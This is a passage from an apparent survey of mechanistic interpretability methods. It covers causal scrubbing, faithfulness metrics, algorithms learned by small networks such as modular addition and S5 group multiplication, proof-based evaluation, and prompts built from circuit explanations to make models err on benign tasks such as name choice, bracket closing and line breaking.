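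The second case was induction, the continuation of a repeated sequence. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", a model that has learned induction predicts "ley". In the simple account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it. An induction head in the second layer then attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position. Redwood Research tested this account on a two-layer model without MLPs, using web text on which induction was likely to help, and found that the account recovered 35% of the loss.

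The researchers then loosened the hypothesis. They let the induction head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, let more information from the first layer reach its queries and values, and gave special treatment to three first-layer heads that attend to repeats of the current token. These changes raised the score to 86%. The revised hypothesis describes the model much better than the simple one, but the researchers used the score to choose the changes, so the 86% is less independent evidence than it would be for an explanation written beforehand. They add in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* that the final hypotheses were neither fully specific nor fully understandable to people.

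### What causal scrubbing can miss

Redwood Research acknowledged that the method requires an exact match on each quantity, which works poorly for continuous quantities because nearly equal values should be interchangeable. The method also requires the dataset to contain other inputs with the right property. For example, a hypothesis about a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 of a text can't be tested if only one text has that name at those positions.

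A more serious problem is that the method can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the dataset, and barely distinguishes two that usually do. An early explanation of the bracket network included a test for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but left out the check on the first bracket. It recovered 88%, against 93% for the corrected version, and the lower score didn't show that a condition was missing. Strings that would separate the two versions, such as ")(()", are the ones needed to test the explanation on new inputs, but the dataset had too few of them to change the average much.

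A false or incomplete explanation can also score too well. Suppose a network uses a shortcut that works only on some inputs, and has other parts that suppress it on the rest. On inputs where the shortcut works, the suppressing parts only reduce performance. An explanation that omits them makes the shortcut look more effective than it is, which can hide that the explanation also omits something that helps the network perform well.

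Mixing activations from many inputs can also raise the score. In one bracket experiment, the researchers replaced the whole vector entering the nesting head at each position with a vector from another string, and the score was 77%. They then split that vector into the contributions of different layers and drew each from a different string. This tested a stronger claim, so the score should have fallen, but it rose to 84%. Mixing the separate contributions had partly averaged out a signal that the explanation didn't account for, so the researchers did not treat the higher score as a real improvement.

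Their proposed remedy is to let an adversary add details to the hypothesis. If an added detail changes the score a lot, the original explanation omitted something important. In the bracket experiment, the adversary could require all the contributions at a position to come from the same string, which would return the score to 77%.

The researchers also found the scores hard to interpret. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, wrote some months later that he had been wrong to think he knew what "loss explained" meant. He could not say whether a score of 20% or 50% meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with minor omissions. He suggested using the score to search for explanations, then judging the results by a practical task such as constructing adversarial examples. In a later review he described the method's results on the IOI circuit as mediocre. Variengien, who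 had helped find that circuit, had run one of the method's tests on it with every MLP layer left intact. This matched the original claim about the circuit, which didn't cover the MLPs, but any score from the test includes the MLPs' unexplained contribution.

### What an average hides

The autoencoder that recovered 95% of the loss still had an average loss 0.1 nats above the full model's. That excess could be spread evenly across inputs, or it could be 5 nats on 2% of inputs and zero on the rest (0.02 × 5 = 0.1). An excess of 5 nats divides the probability of the right token by about 148, so a token with a probability of 0.5 under the full model would drop to 0.003. Either pattern could be acceptable to someone who cares about typical text, but the second would make the explanation useless on that 2% of inputs to someone who wants to foresee rare failures.

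The rare errors may be even larger, because the network can do better under an explanation than by itself. If the loss falls by 0.1 on 98% of inputs and rises by 9.9 on the other 2%, the average excess is still 0.1.

Cancellation is worse for signed quantities such as the logit difference. Suppose the full model's difference is 3.5 on every IOI sentence, while the circuit's is 8 on half of them and −1 on the other half. The circuit's average is also 3.5, so its faithfulness is 100%, even though it gives the wrong name the higher logit on half the sentences. The simplest protection is to take the absolute error on each sentence before averaging, which gives an average error of 4.5 here. KL divergence values can't cancel either, since they are never negative, but their average can still hide a few very large ones. Some researchers therefore search for the individual inputs with the highest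 KL.

A circuit's score can depend on whether the percentage is calculated before or after averaging across sentences. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, the circuit's are 3 and 1, and the ablated network's are zero. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 89%. Calculating the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. The circuit therefore appears to fall short of the model under the first method and to overshoot it under the second.

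### How scores depend on method

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when a layer of attention heads is ablated, later layers often compensate, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. A component's direct effect on the output was therefore a poor predictor of the damage from removing it. This result gave researchers reason to be cautious about ablation scores, because a network can work differently when damaged than when intact.

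*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) replaced a single score with a set of statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Other researchers had found four of these in trained transformers. The other two were synthetic, in networks whose weights a compiler had generated from a written program, so the correct circuits were known. Three of the tests check for properties that an ideal circuit would have.

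- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often, with the circuit ahead on between 40% and 60% of inputs.
- **Independence:** with the circuit removed, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relation to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant connection that someone has added at random.

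The synthetic circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI circuit failed all three, as did the greater-than circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. The induction and Python documentation circuits are small and come from toy transformers, while the IOI and greater-than circuits come from GPT-2 small.

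A circuit fails the equivalence test if it is slightly worse than the model on every input, even with a faithfulness of 99%, but passes if it is far better on half the inputs and far worse on the other half. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no significant discrepancy, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss a real one.

The IOI and greater-than circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness. As they removed connections from the IOI circuit, its faithfulness sometimes rose and sometimes fell, perhaps because of the negative name movers.

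Shi and colleagues found that one result depended on the method of ablation. When they replaced activations with those from a similar prompt, such as one with "1901" in place of "1973" for the greater-than task, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, for both greater-than and IOI. This did not happen when they set activations to zero. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

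Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in how researchers ablate the network outside the circuit. In their view, a score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit, because the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. For example, if the network outside the IOI circuit supplies averages over sentences from the same template, the circuit already receives the information that a name should come next. If the averages were over ordinary web text, the circuit would have to compute that information too.

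Researchers have still not settled on a standard. Makou and colleagues warned about forms of ablation as recently as 2026, and Barez and colleagues describe continuing calls for interpretability claims that others can reproduce and refute. A faithfulness score is reproducible only if the paper states the form of ablation, the reference inputs, the metric and the order of averaging.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code with most weights fixed at zero. They tested circuits for 20 simple tasks by holding every node outside the circuit at its average over the whole training distribution, the more demanding choice of average. They required each circuit to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token, and compared the sizes of the smallest circuits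 that did so rather than their scores. This avoids rewarding circuits for being large, since adding connections could make them as accurate as the researchers liked. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing the circuits' nodes severely damaged performance, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient under this ablation. However, the researchers searched for circuits that kept the loss low under that same ablation, so the circuits might score worse under another.

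## Small trained networks whose algorithm can be written down

An average fit score can hide rare large errors. These errors are easier to find in a network with so few possible inputs that researchers can check every one. For example, a network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs.

Comparing answers is a poor test of an explanation, because every procedure that adds correctly gives the same answers. To tell two explanations apart, researchers have to compare finer predictions, such as the size of each logit, the effect of an intervention, or the mistakes a damaged network makes.

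### Modular addition

In modular addition, the count restarts after a fixed number, as on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 is 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The main network trained on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. It memorised these first and began to get the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as grokking.

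They concluded that the trained network adds by rotation.

1. The embedding turns each number a into an angle w × a and stores its sine and cosine. Here w = 2πk/113, and the network uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), so every number has a place on five different circles.
2. The attention and MLP layers add the two angles, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
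3. For every candidate answer c, the last matrices rotate back by c and add up the five circles:

logit of c ≈ sum over the five values of k of α × cos(w(a + b − c)), with a separate weight α for each k

For 100 + 50, the correct answer is c = 37, which makes a + b − c equal to 113. That is a whole number of turns on every circle, so all five cosines are 1. For c = 38, the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97. With all weights set to 1, the logit is the sum of the cosines, which is 5 for 37 and −1.97 for 38. The first circle alone would separate the two by only 0.29.

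The formula predicts a logit for each of 113 candidates on each of 12,769 pairs, more than 1.4 million logits in all. With five fitted weights, it accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. So few weights leave little room for overfitting, even allowing for the choice of five frequencies out of 56. Interventions also supported the formula. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

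Replacing the network's logits with the formula reduced the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. This is good evidence that the unexplained 5% of the variance does not help the network add. The lower loss also shows a small mismatch between the formula and the network, since an exact description would have given the same loss. In the MLP, 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a simple function of one frequency, and the other 79 did not.

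The explanation was less useful for predicting how training would go. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss using only the five frequencies and found that this loss began to fall long before performance on unseen pairs improved. But they took those frequencies from the finished network and had no general way to predict when the improvement would come.

### Clocks and pizzas

Another network can learn the same task, place the numbers on the same kind of circle, and still add differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention is constant, both trained to add modulo 59. The standard network adds angles as described above. They call this the clock algorithm. They argued that the constant-attention network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle.

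All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can read off the answer from the line, or "pizza slice", on which the midpoint falls. How far the midpoint lies from the centre depends on the difference between the numbers. For a single circle the two algorithms give

clock logit = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza logit = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The following pairs all add up to 8 on a 12-hour clock.

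| Pair | Difference | Clock logit for 8 | Pizza logit for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 + 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 + 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers in the last row are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, but they add up to 10, a different sum. A pizza network with one circle therefore cannot distinguish the two sums.

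Zhong and colleagues measured this with a score called distance irrelevance. They calculated the standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among input pairs with the same difference, averaged these standard deviations, and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A score near 0 means that the difference between the inputs largely determines the logit. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85.

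The weakness does not show in the full networks because they use several circles, and numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. The researchers therefore restricted the embeddings to one circle at a time. The constant-attention network's accuracy then dropped to zero at particular differences between the two inputs, as the pizza formula predicts, while the standard network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With three circles, the constant-attention network reached 91.4% accuracy and the standard network reached 100%.

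On each isolated circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, and the clock formula for about 75%. Someone who had tried only the clock formula might have accepted 75% as a decent but noisy fit, although the formula incorrectly predicts which sums are hard. When one circle was isolated in the standard network, the logits varied with the sum a + b, which the clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues conjectured that the network's final step is imperfect when only one circle remains.

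### Sums with long carries

Carries in ordinary addition offer a chance to predict errors in an undamaged network. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Quirke and Barez (2023) found that transformers trained on addition split the task into parallel streams, one for each digit, and use different algorithms for different positions. Their explanation implies that the network should fail on certain rare carry patterns. Barez and colleagues also cite 2026 work on addition by Quirke and other colleagues.

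A simplified version shows where such failures come from. Suppose the stream for each digit of the answer receives only its own pair of digits and the pair to its right. The pair on the right produces a carry if it adds up to 10 or more, and none if it adds up to 8 or less. If it adds up to exactly 9, the carry depends on digits further to the right, which the stream doesn't receive. Suppose the stream adds no carry in that case.

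Take 445 + 556, which is 1001.

- Units: 5 + 6 = 11, so the stream writes 1.
- Tens: 4 + 5 = 9, plus a carry from the units, so it writes 0.
- Hundreds: 4 + 5 = 9, but the tens pair adds up to 9, so the stream misses the carry and writes 9.
- Thousands: the hundreds pair also adds up to 9, so the stream misses that carry as well and writes 0.

The forecast is therefore 0901. If each stream could see two pairs to its right, it would get the hundreds digit right but still miss the last carry, and the forecast would be 0001. Predicting a specific wrong answer is much riskier than predicting that the network will make some mistake, and here it also distinguishes two versions of the explanation. The sum 445 + 554 = 999 could serve as a control, since it has the same run of nines but no carry to pass along, and both versions predict that the network gets it right.

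With random digits, streams with access to only one digit pair to the right would fail on 9% of three-digit sums, and streams with access to two pairs would fail on 0.45%. A network could therefore score above 99.5% on random sums while failing every sum of one particular kind. Someone with the explanation can write as many of those sums as they like.

### Three accounts of the same network

Modular addition is a simple example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. A harder example is S₅, the group of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. A network with one hidden layer can learn the right result for all 14,400 ordered pairs. Three teams have studied such networks, and each produced a different account of how they work.

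*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix. To score a candidate answer c for the inputs a and b, it would multiply the matrices of a, b and the inverse of c and take the trace, the sum of the entries on the diagonal. If c is right, the three matrices cancel out and the trace is as large as possible. With 5 × 5 matrices of zeros and ones, the trace is the number of objects that end up where they started, which is 5 when the matrices cancel out and at most 3 otherwise.

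In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a simple case where the matrices are single numbers. Nearly every neuron took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. A coset here is a set of rearrangements with something in common, such as the 24 that move a given object to a given place.

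In their account, a neuron receives one number from each input, say 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The two numbers sum to zero if and only if the combined rearrangement belongs to a certain family. If the sum isn't zero, the neuron may fire, which rules that family out. Many neurons together rule out every answer but one. ReLU, the neuron's nonlinear function, sets negative sums to zero, so half of this information is lost and other neurons with opposite signs have to supply it.

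Stander and colleagues derived forecasts from this account and tested them on 128 networks.

| Change to the network | Forecast | Mean accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | Failure | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's numbers | Failure | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | No harm | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | No harm, lower loss | 100%, with lower loss |

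The last prediction is the riskiest, because one would normally expect replacing a network's nonlinear function after training to damage it. Stander and colleagues pointed out that the matrix account does not predict the improvement. They also argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits the coset account equally well. For example, the logits correlate with the trace, but the number of cosets that the candidate shares with the right answer also correlates with the trace.

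In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on a network that the coset account cannot describe. The results went in the same direction, so the forecasts can come true even where the account is false. Wu and colleagues also objected that the account is too loose to explain why the network is accurate, because many sets of numbers cancel in the right cases and some of them also nearly cancel in the wrong ones.

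Their own account combines the other two. The relevant matrices for S₅ act on a four-dimensional space that contains five evenly spaced vectors, and every matrix permutes these vectors. (For four objects, the vectors are the corners of a tetrahedron.) Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, so a complete circuit needs at least 5 × 5 = 25 neurons. Each neuron's weights look like matrix entries, as Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had noticed, because the matrices move the vectors. The weights also take only a few values, as Stander and colleagues had noticed, because the permutations that move one vector to a given place form a coset.

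The combined account explains why networks learn one type of 4 × 4 matrix much more often than another of the same size. The smallest set of vectors that the rarer type shuffles has ten members, so its circuit needs 100 neurons instead of 25. The frequencies were already known, so the account accommodates this result rather than predicting it. The account also implies that a candidate's logit should depend only on how the candidate differs from the right answer, so the right answer should lead by the same margin on all 14,400 pairs. Researchers can check this on any network of this kind.

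### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues scored the rival accounts with a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which uses an explanation to prove that a network's accuracy over all inputs is at least some figure. Running every input proves the exact accuracy without an explanation. An explanation should allow a shorter proof, because it identifies inputs that the network treats alike and parts that can be ignored. A good explanation lets one prove a high minimum accuracy with a short calculation.

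The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is false, so the proof, unlike an ordinary ablation, has to allow for the worst values that the unexplained parts of the network could take. A mistaken explanation gives a low guarantee but never a false one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the method rewards accuracy and simplicity together, whereas a fit score does not depend on the explanation's length.

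Gross and colleagues tested an explanation of 151 small transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head and no MLP. According to their explanation, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. On the input 50, 49, 49, 49, the head would give 53% of its attention to the 50 and 47% to the three 49s together, so inputs like this should have some of the smallest margins between the right answer and a wrong one. Copying was unreliable only for numbers below about 7, which matters on roughly one input in 10,000.

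There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The simplest proof that uses the explanation relies on how the network's parts combine. If the network is right on certain related inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original input, so the proof only has to check those related inputs. More complex proofs use the whole explanation and replace the attention pattern with a single scale for the size of the numbers.

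| Proof | Arithmetic operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The third proof gives a weaker guarantee than the second because it simplifies more and must assume the worst case for everything it simplifies away. Knowing which quantities hardly vary made it possible to recover some of the loss. Without that refinement, a proof of the same length guaranteed only 34.9%. Among proofs of equal length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely, so the guarantee measures how well the explanation fits.

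However, assuming the worst case can be far too pessimistic. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the four matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the errors were small. But a proof that allowed for these errors combining in the worst possible way could guarantee almost nothing. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer.

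For the group networks, Wu and colleagues used the explanation to build an idealised copy of each network. For each pair of inputs, they checked whether the right answer's lead in the copy was larger than the largest possible difference between the copy's logits and the real ones. If the right answer leads by 10 and the difference can be at most 8, the real network must also be right. The share of pairs that pass is the guaranteed accuracy.

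| Basis of the proof | Mean guarantee over 100 networks | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |
| Combined account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The 50.4% figure averages over two very different groups of networks. The combined account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half. When the researchers inspected the networks, they found that 45 departed from the account in identifiable ways, such as lacking some of the required pairs of vectors. The mean guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%. This mean is slightly inflated, because the researchers learned what to look for by studying networks on which their proof had failed.

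The 0% guarantee for the coset account is weak evidence against it. Wu and colleagues had to turn an informal explanation into a proof themselves, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strict. They also could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account, which treats the ReLU step as a black box. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one may only mean that nobody has found the right proof. A failed intervention forecast, by contrast, would have been strong evidence against the coset account, but the successful forecasts did little to support it.

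### Estimating from weights instead of samples

Seeking a good estimate instead of a guarantee can avoid the pessimism of proofs. Gross and colleagues suggested this as a next step, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded their project, has pursued it. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output over random inputs from its weights, without running the network on any inputs.

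For example, suppose a single neuron computes ReLU(3x + 4y), where x and y are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Then 3x + 4y is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, so the neuron's average output is exactly 5/√(2π), which is about 1.99. Estimating that average by sampling, with a typical error of 0.01, would take about 85,000 samples.

In a deep network, the values are no longer exactly normal after the first layer. The method therefore tracks their means and covariances from layer to layer, and can also track higher-order terms, called cumulants, that measure the departure from a normal distribution. Including more terms makes the estimate more accurate but the calculation longer.

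Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that, for networks with polynomial activation functions, fixed depth and large width n, the best version of the method reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rare outputs. Sampling takes about a million inputs to produce a one-in-a-million event once, whereas a calculation from the weights doesn't require the event to occur.

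This tests predictive power against a demanding baseline, since sampling is the best most people could do from behaviour alone. But the networks in the main experiments had random weights, so they had learned no algorithm to find, and the method produces a number without describing a mechanism. Trained networks are harder because training creates dependencies between weights that the theory assumes are absent.

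### From small networks to large ones

A language model has too many possible inputs to enumerate. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are more than 10⁷⁰ possible texts of 15 tokens. Even for the task of finding the largest number, Gross and colleagues used inputs of four numbers in their main experiments because that was the greatest length at which they could feasibly run every input. A proof about accuracy also needs an exact definition of the right answer, which exists for addition, board games and formal mathematics but not for helpful replies to questions.

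The small networks were favourable cases in other ways. Stander and colleagues studied only networks that had reached perfect accuracy on unseen pairs, because such networks often have cleaner circuits. They also had well-developed mathematics for the task, but still found the work difficult and the result surprising. Nanda and colleagues caution that their network solves one task with one circuit, while larger models solve harder tasks with many circuits. The 79 neurons that did not fit their formula made little difference to modular addition, but a large model might use such neurons for something else.

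Results may not carry over even between small networks. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks of the same design on S₅, varying only the random starting weights, yet the combined account fitted just 55 of them. Populations of bracket classifiers raise the same problem. A complete explanation of how one small transformer adds is therefore only a hypothesis about how a large language model does arithmetic, and it must be tested on that model.

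## Language-model circuits used to construct prompts that should fail

A circuit that relies on a shortcut should fail on prompts where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so testers can use an explanation of the circuit to work out which prompts to try. Researchers have done this for several harmless tasks, such as choosing a name, closing a bracket or ending a line.

### Repeating the recipient's name

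In 2022, Wang and colleagues used their account of how GPT-2 small picks a name to construct prompts on which the model should fail. According to that account, the model detects which name occurs twice and suppresses it. They therefore repeated the recipient's name too, by inserting a remark such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John hands over the gift. They wrote five such remarks, all unrelated to the gift. In the control prompts, the extra sentence was about John, so "John" occurred three times and "Mary" once.

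| Prompts | Mean logit difference | Mean probability of the right name | Wrong name ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about the giver | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about the recipient | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that an extra sentence doesn't by itself make the model fail. But the control isn't neutral, because a third "John" makes it even clearer which name to suppress. That may be why the model did slightly better on these prompts than on ordinary ones. An extra sentence that mentioned neither person would have tested the effect of an interruption more directly.

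The explanation correctly predicted the direction of the change but did not specify its size. If the two signals of repetition had cancelled out exactly, the average difference would have been about zero, and the model would have ranked the wrong name higher about half the time. About a third of the preference for the right name remained, so something else in the network still distinguished Mary from John. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which never happened on the sentences they had used to work out the circuit. They said they did not fully understand the mechanism on the new prompts.

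The table fits equally well with a much simpler theory, that the model gives a higher probability to whichever name occurs less often. Like the circuit, this theory predicts "Mary" on the ordinary and control prompts and a tie on the others. As Wang and colleagues conceded, someone could have found these prompts without the circuit. The result is therefore good evidence that repetition matters, but hardly evidence for the particular 26 heads. Adding a remark such as "She had a good day" would rule out at least one rival theory. It mentions Mary again without repeating her name, so it should cause errors in a model that tracks how often each person is mentioned, but not in one that detects repeated names.

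### Counting brackets by averaging

A circuit for closing brackets led to a less obvious prediction. One task Gao and colleagues gave their weight-sparse transformers was to finish a Python list, writing "]" after a flat list such as "[4, 7, 2" and "]]" after a nested one such as "[[4, 7, 2". They concluded that the model uses a method that takes less computation than counting the open brackets, which is what a programmer would do.

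1. **Mark the brackets.** The embedding of every "[" token writes a signal to three entries of the residual stream.
2. **Average.** A head in layer 2 attends equally to every token so far, because its queries are almost zero and its keys are the same everywhere. Its output is the bracket signal averaged over the whole text, which it stores in a single entry of the stream.
3. **Apply a threshold.** A head in layer 4 uses this average as its query. By default it attends to an attention sink, a place where a head can put its attention when it has nothing to report. If the average is high enough, its attention moves from the sink to the text, and its output then makes "]]" more likely.

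The simplified circuit has seven nodes and four connections. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each circuit they interpreted by hand, and they say they are "reasonably confident" in this one.

An average depends on the length of the text as well as on the number of brackets, and both can mislead the model. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose the second head's share of attention on the text is

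attention = 1 / (1 + e^(15 − 100 × average))

which is 50% when 15% of the tokens are opening brackets. Above that level the model writes "]]".

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Attention | Model writes | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 1% | ] | ] |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 99% | ]] | ]] |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray "[" | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | 84% | ]] | ] |
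| Flat list after a comment without one | 1 | 12 | 0.08 | 0.1% | ] | ] |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 1% | ] | ]] |
| Long flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | less than 0.1% | ] | ] |

The third row gives the first forecast. Python ignores comments, so a bracket inside one doesn't affect how the list should end, but it raises the average. When Gao and colleagues put an unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list, the model wrongly predicted a double bracket. Their main text presents this as an example without a success rate, so it shows that the attack can work but not how reliably.

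The fifth row shows the second forecast, which Gao and colleagues call context dilution. Adding more items to a nested list leaves the number of brackets unchanged but lowers the average the model stores, until the model treats the list as flat. This happened in the complete network, including the parts the researchers had pruned to find the circuit. The errors also closely tracked the strength of the stored average, as they should if the explanation is correct. Gao and colleagues present both attacks as consequences of the circuit they had already worked out, so by their account they made the forecasts before testing them.

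Someone who didn't know about the circuit might also have expected a small model to struggle with long lists. The circuit implies, more specifically, that dilution should turn "]]" into "]" and never the reverse. A model that failed to track the brackets might make both mistakes, so long flat lists are the natural control. The averaging account also implies that the decline should be gradual. With the invented numbers, the attention is 84% for a nested list of 12 tokens, 33% for 14 and 8% for 16.

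A tester could check further consequences of the explanation. Gao and colleagues describe no signal for closing brackets. If there is none, a complete pair such as "[x]" in a comment should raise the average just as a stray bracket does, even though it leaves nothing open. If the threshold is 15%, the circuit would also treat a flat list of six tokens with one opening bracket as nested, although the real threshold may be high enough to prevent this.

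Context dilution also occurred in ordinary dense transformers of similar ability, so the weakness isn't limited to sparse models. This matters because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones and are unlikely ever to be competitive. The result also confirmed a prediction about networks whose circuits nobody had traced. It is weaker evidence about how the dense models work, because they may average the brackets in the same way or handle long lists badly for a different reason. To find out which, researchers could look for a signal in the dense models that shrinks in proportion to the length of the text, then restore it to its original strength and see whether the right answer returns.

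### A marker that disturbs the length of a line

Both of these examples use small models. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) tried something similar on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model made by Anthropic. They studied how it decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, such as old emails and court rulings. The model has to infer the width from earlier lines, and its input tokens aren't labelled with their character counts.

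In the main example, the text is wrapped at 50 characters and the last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the line has to end. The model gave the newline a probability of 0.79. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits on the line.

Gurnee and colleagues described the computation in four stages.

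1. **Count the characters in the line.** Heads in the first two layers use the last newline as a reference point. Each attends to it for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Together they estimate the count as the number of tokens times an average length of about four characters, corrected for unusually long or short tokens.
2. **Measure earlier lines.** A similar process counts the characters between one newline and the next, which shows how wide the text is.
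3. **Compare the two.** Other heads attend to the previous newline when the current count is slightly below the width. Each responds most strongly at a different distance from the edge, and their combined output gives the number of characters left.
4. **Check the next word.** Features late in the network combine the remaining space with the length of the likely next word, and make a newline more probable if the word won't fit.

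They first tested this by intervening on the model's activations. For example, they replaced its internal estimate of 42 characters with its average activation for other counts, which changed the model's newline prediction.

They then looked for an ordinary input that would disturb the count. They examined the counting heads on other kinds of text and found that some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended instead to "@@", a delimiter in git diffs (records of changes to files). Counting from the delimiter can make sense in a diff, since the line of interest may not start at the last newline. The researchers predicted that "@@" would also draw these heads' attention away from the previous newline in ordinary prose, where it has no such meaning.

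The researchers inserted "@@" into the passage about aluminum without changing the length of the lines. The heads attended to "@@" as well as to the newline, as predicted, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a newline. This string would be hard to think of without looking inside the model, so it tests the explanation better than repeating a name does.

The explanation gave a less definite prediction for the output than for the attention heads. If "@@" lowers the model's estimate of the current line's length, the model should treat "aluminum" as fitting and be less likely to end the line. But if it lowers the estimate for an earlier line, the model should infer a narrower page and be more likely to end the line. A precise prediction would have to specify which effect is stronger for a given position of "@@".

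Gurnee and colleagues also inserted 180 different two-character sequences at the same places to test whether any odd pair of characters would have the same effect. Most sequences lowered the probability of a newline moderately, but a newline usually remained the top prediction. Half of the sequences repeated one character, and these were not clearly more disruptive than the mixed ones, which rules out doubling as the explanation. A few sequences had a large effect, and most of these, such as ">>" and "}}", were associated with code or delimiters. Many of the most disruptive sequences also changed the attention of the counting heads considerably.

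The comparison shows that "@@" is unusual, but the researchers had picked out only "@@" beforehand. They found the other disruptive strings by trying them, and then saw that the explanation fitted. Code symbols might instead make the model less likely to treat the text as wrapped prose. They would then lower the probability of a newline without disturbing any count, and the change in attention could be a side effect. Researchers could test this by restoring the heads' original attention while leaving "@@" in the text. If the newline prediction recovers, the change in attention caused the error.

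A second task shows the direction of the error more clearly. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter, and "@@" again misled it, whichever option came first. Its answer depended on how much text followed the marker. Suppose one option has 40 characters, 12 of them after "@@", and the other has 25. A model that starts counting at the marker would wrongly call the 40-character option shorter. If 30 characters came after the marker, it would correctly choose the other option. The researchers observed this reversal, which is hard to explain as general confusion caused by code symbols.

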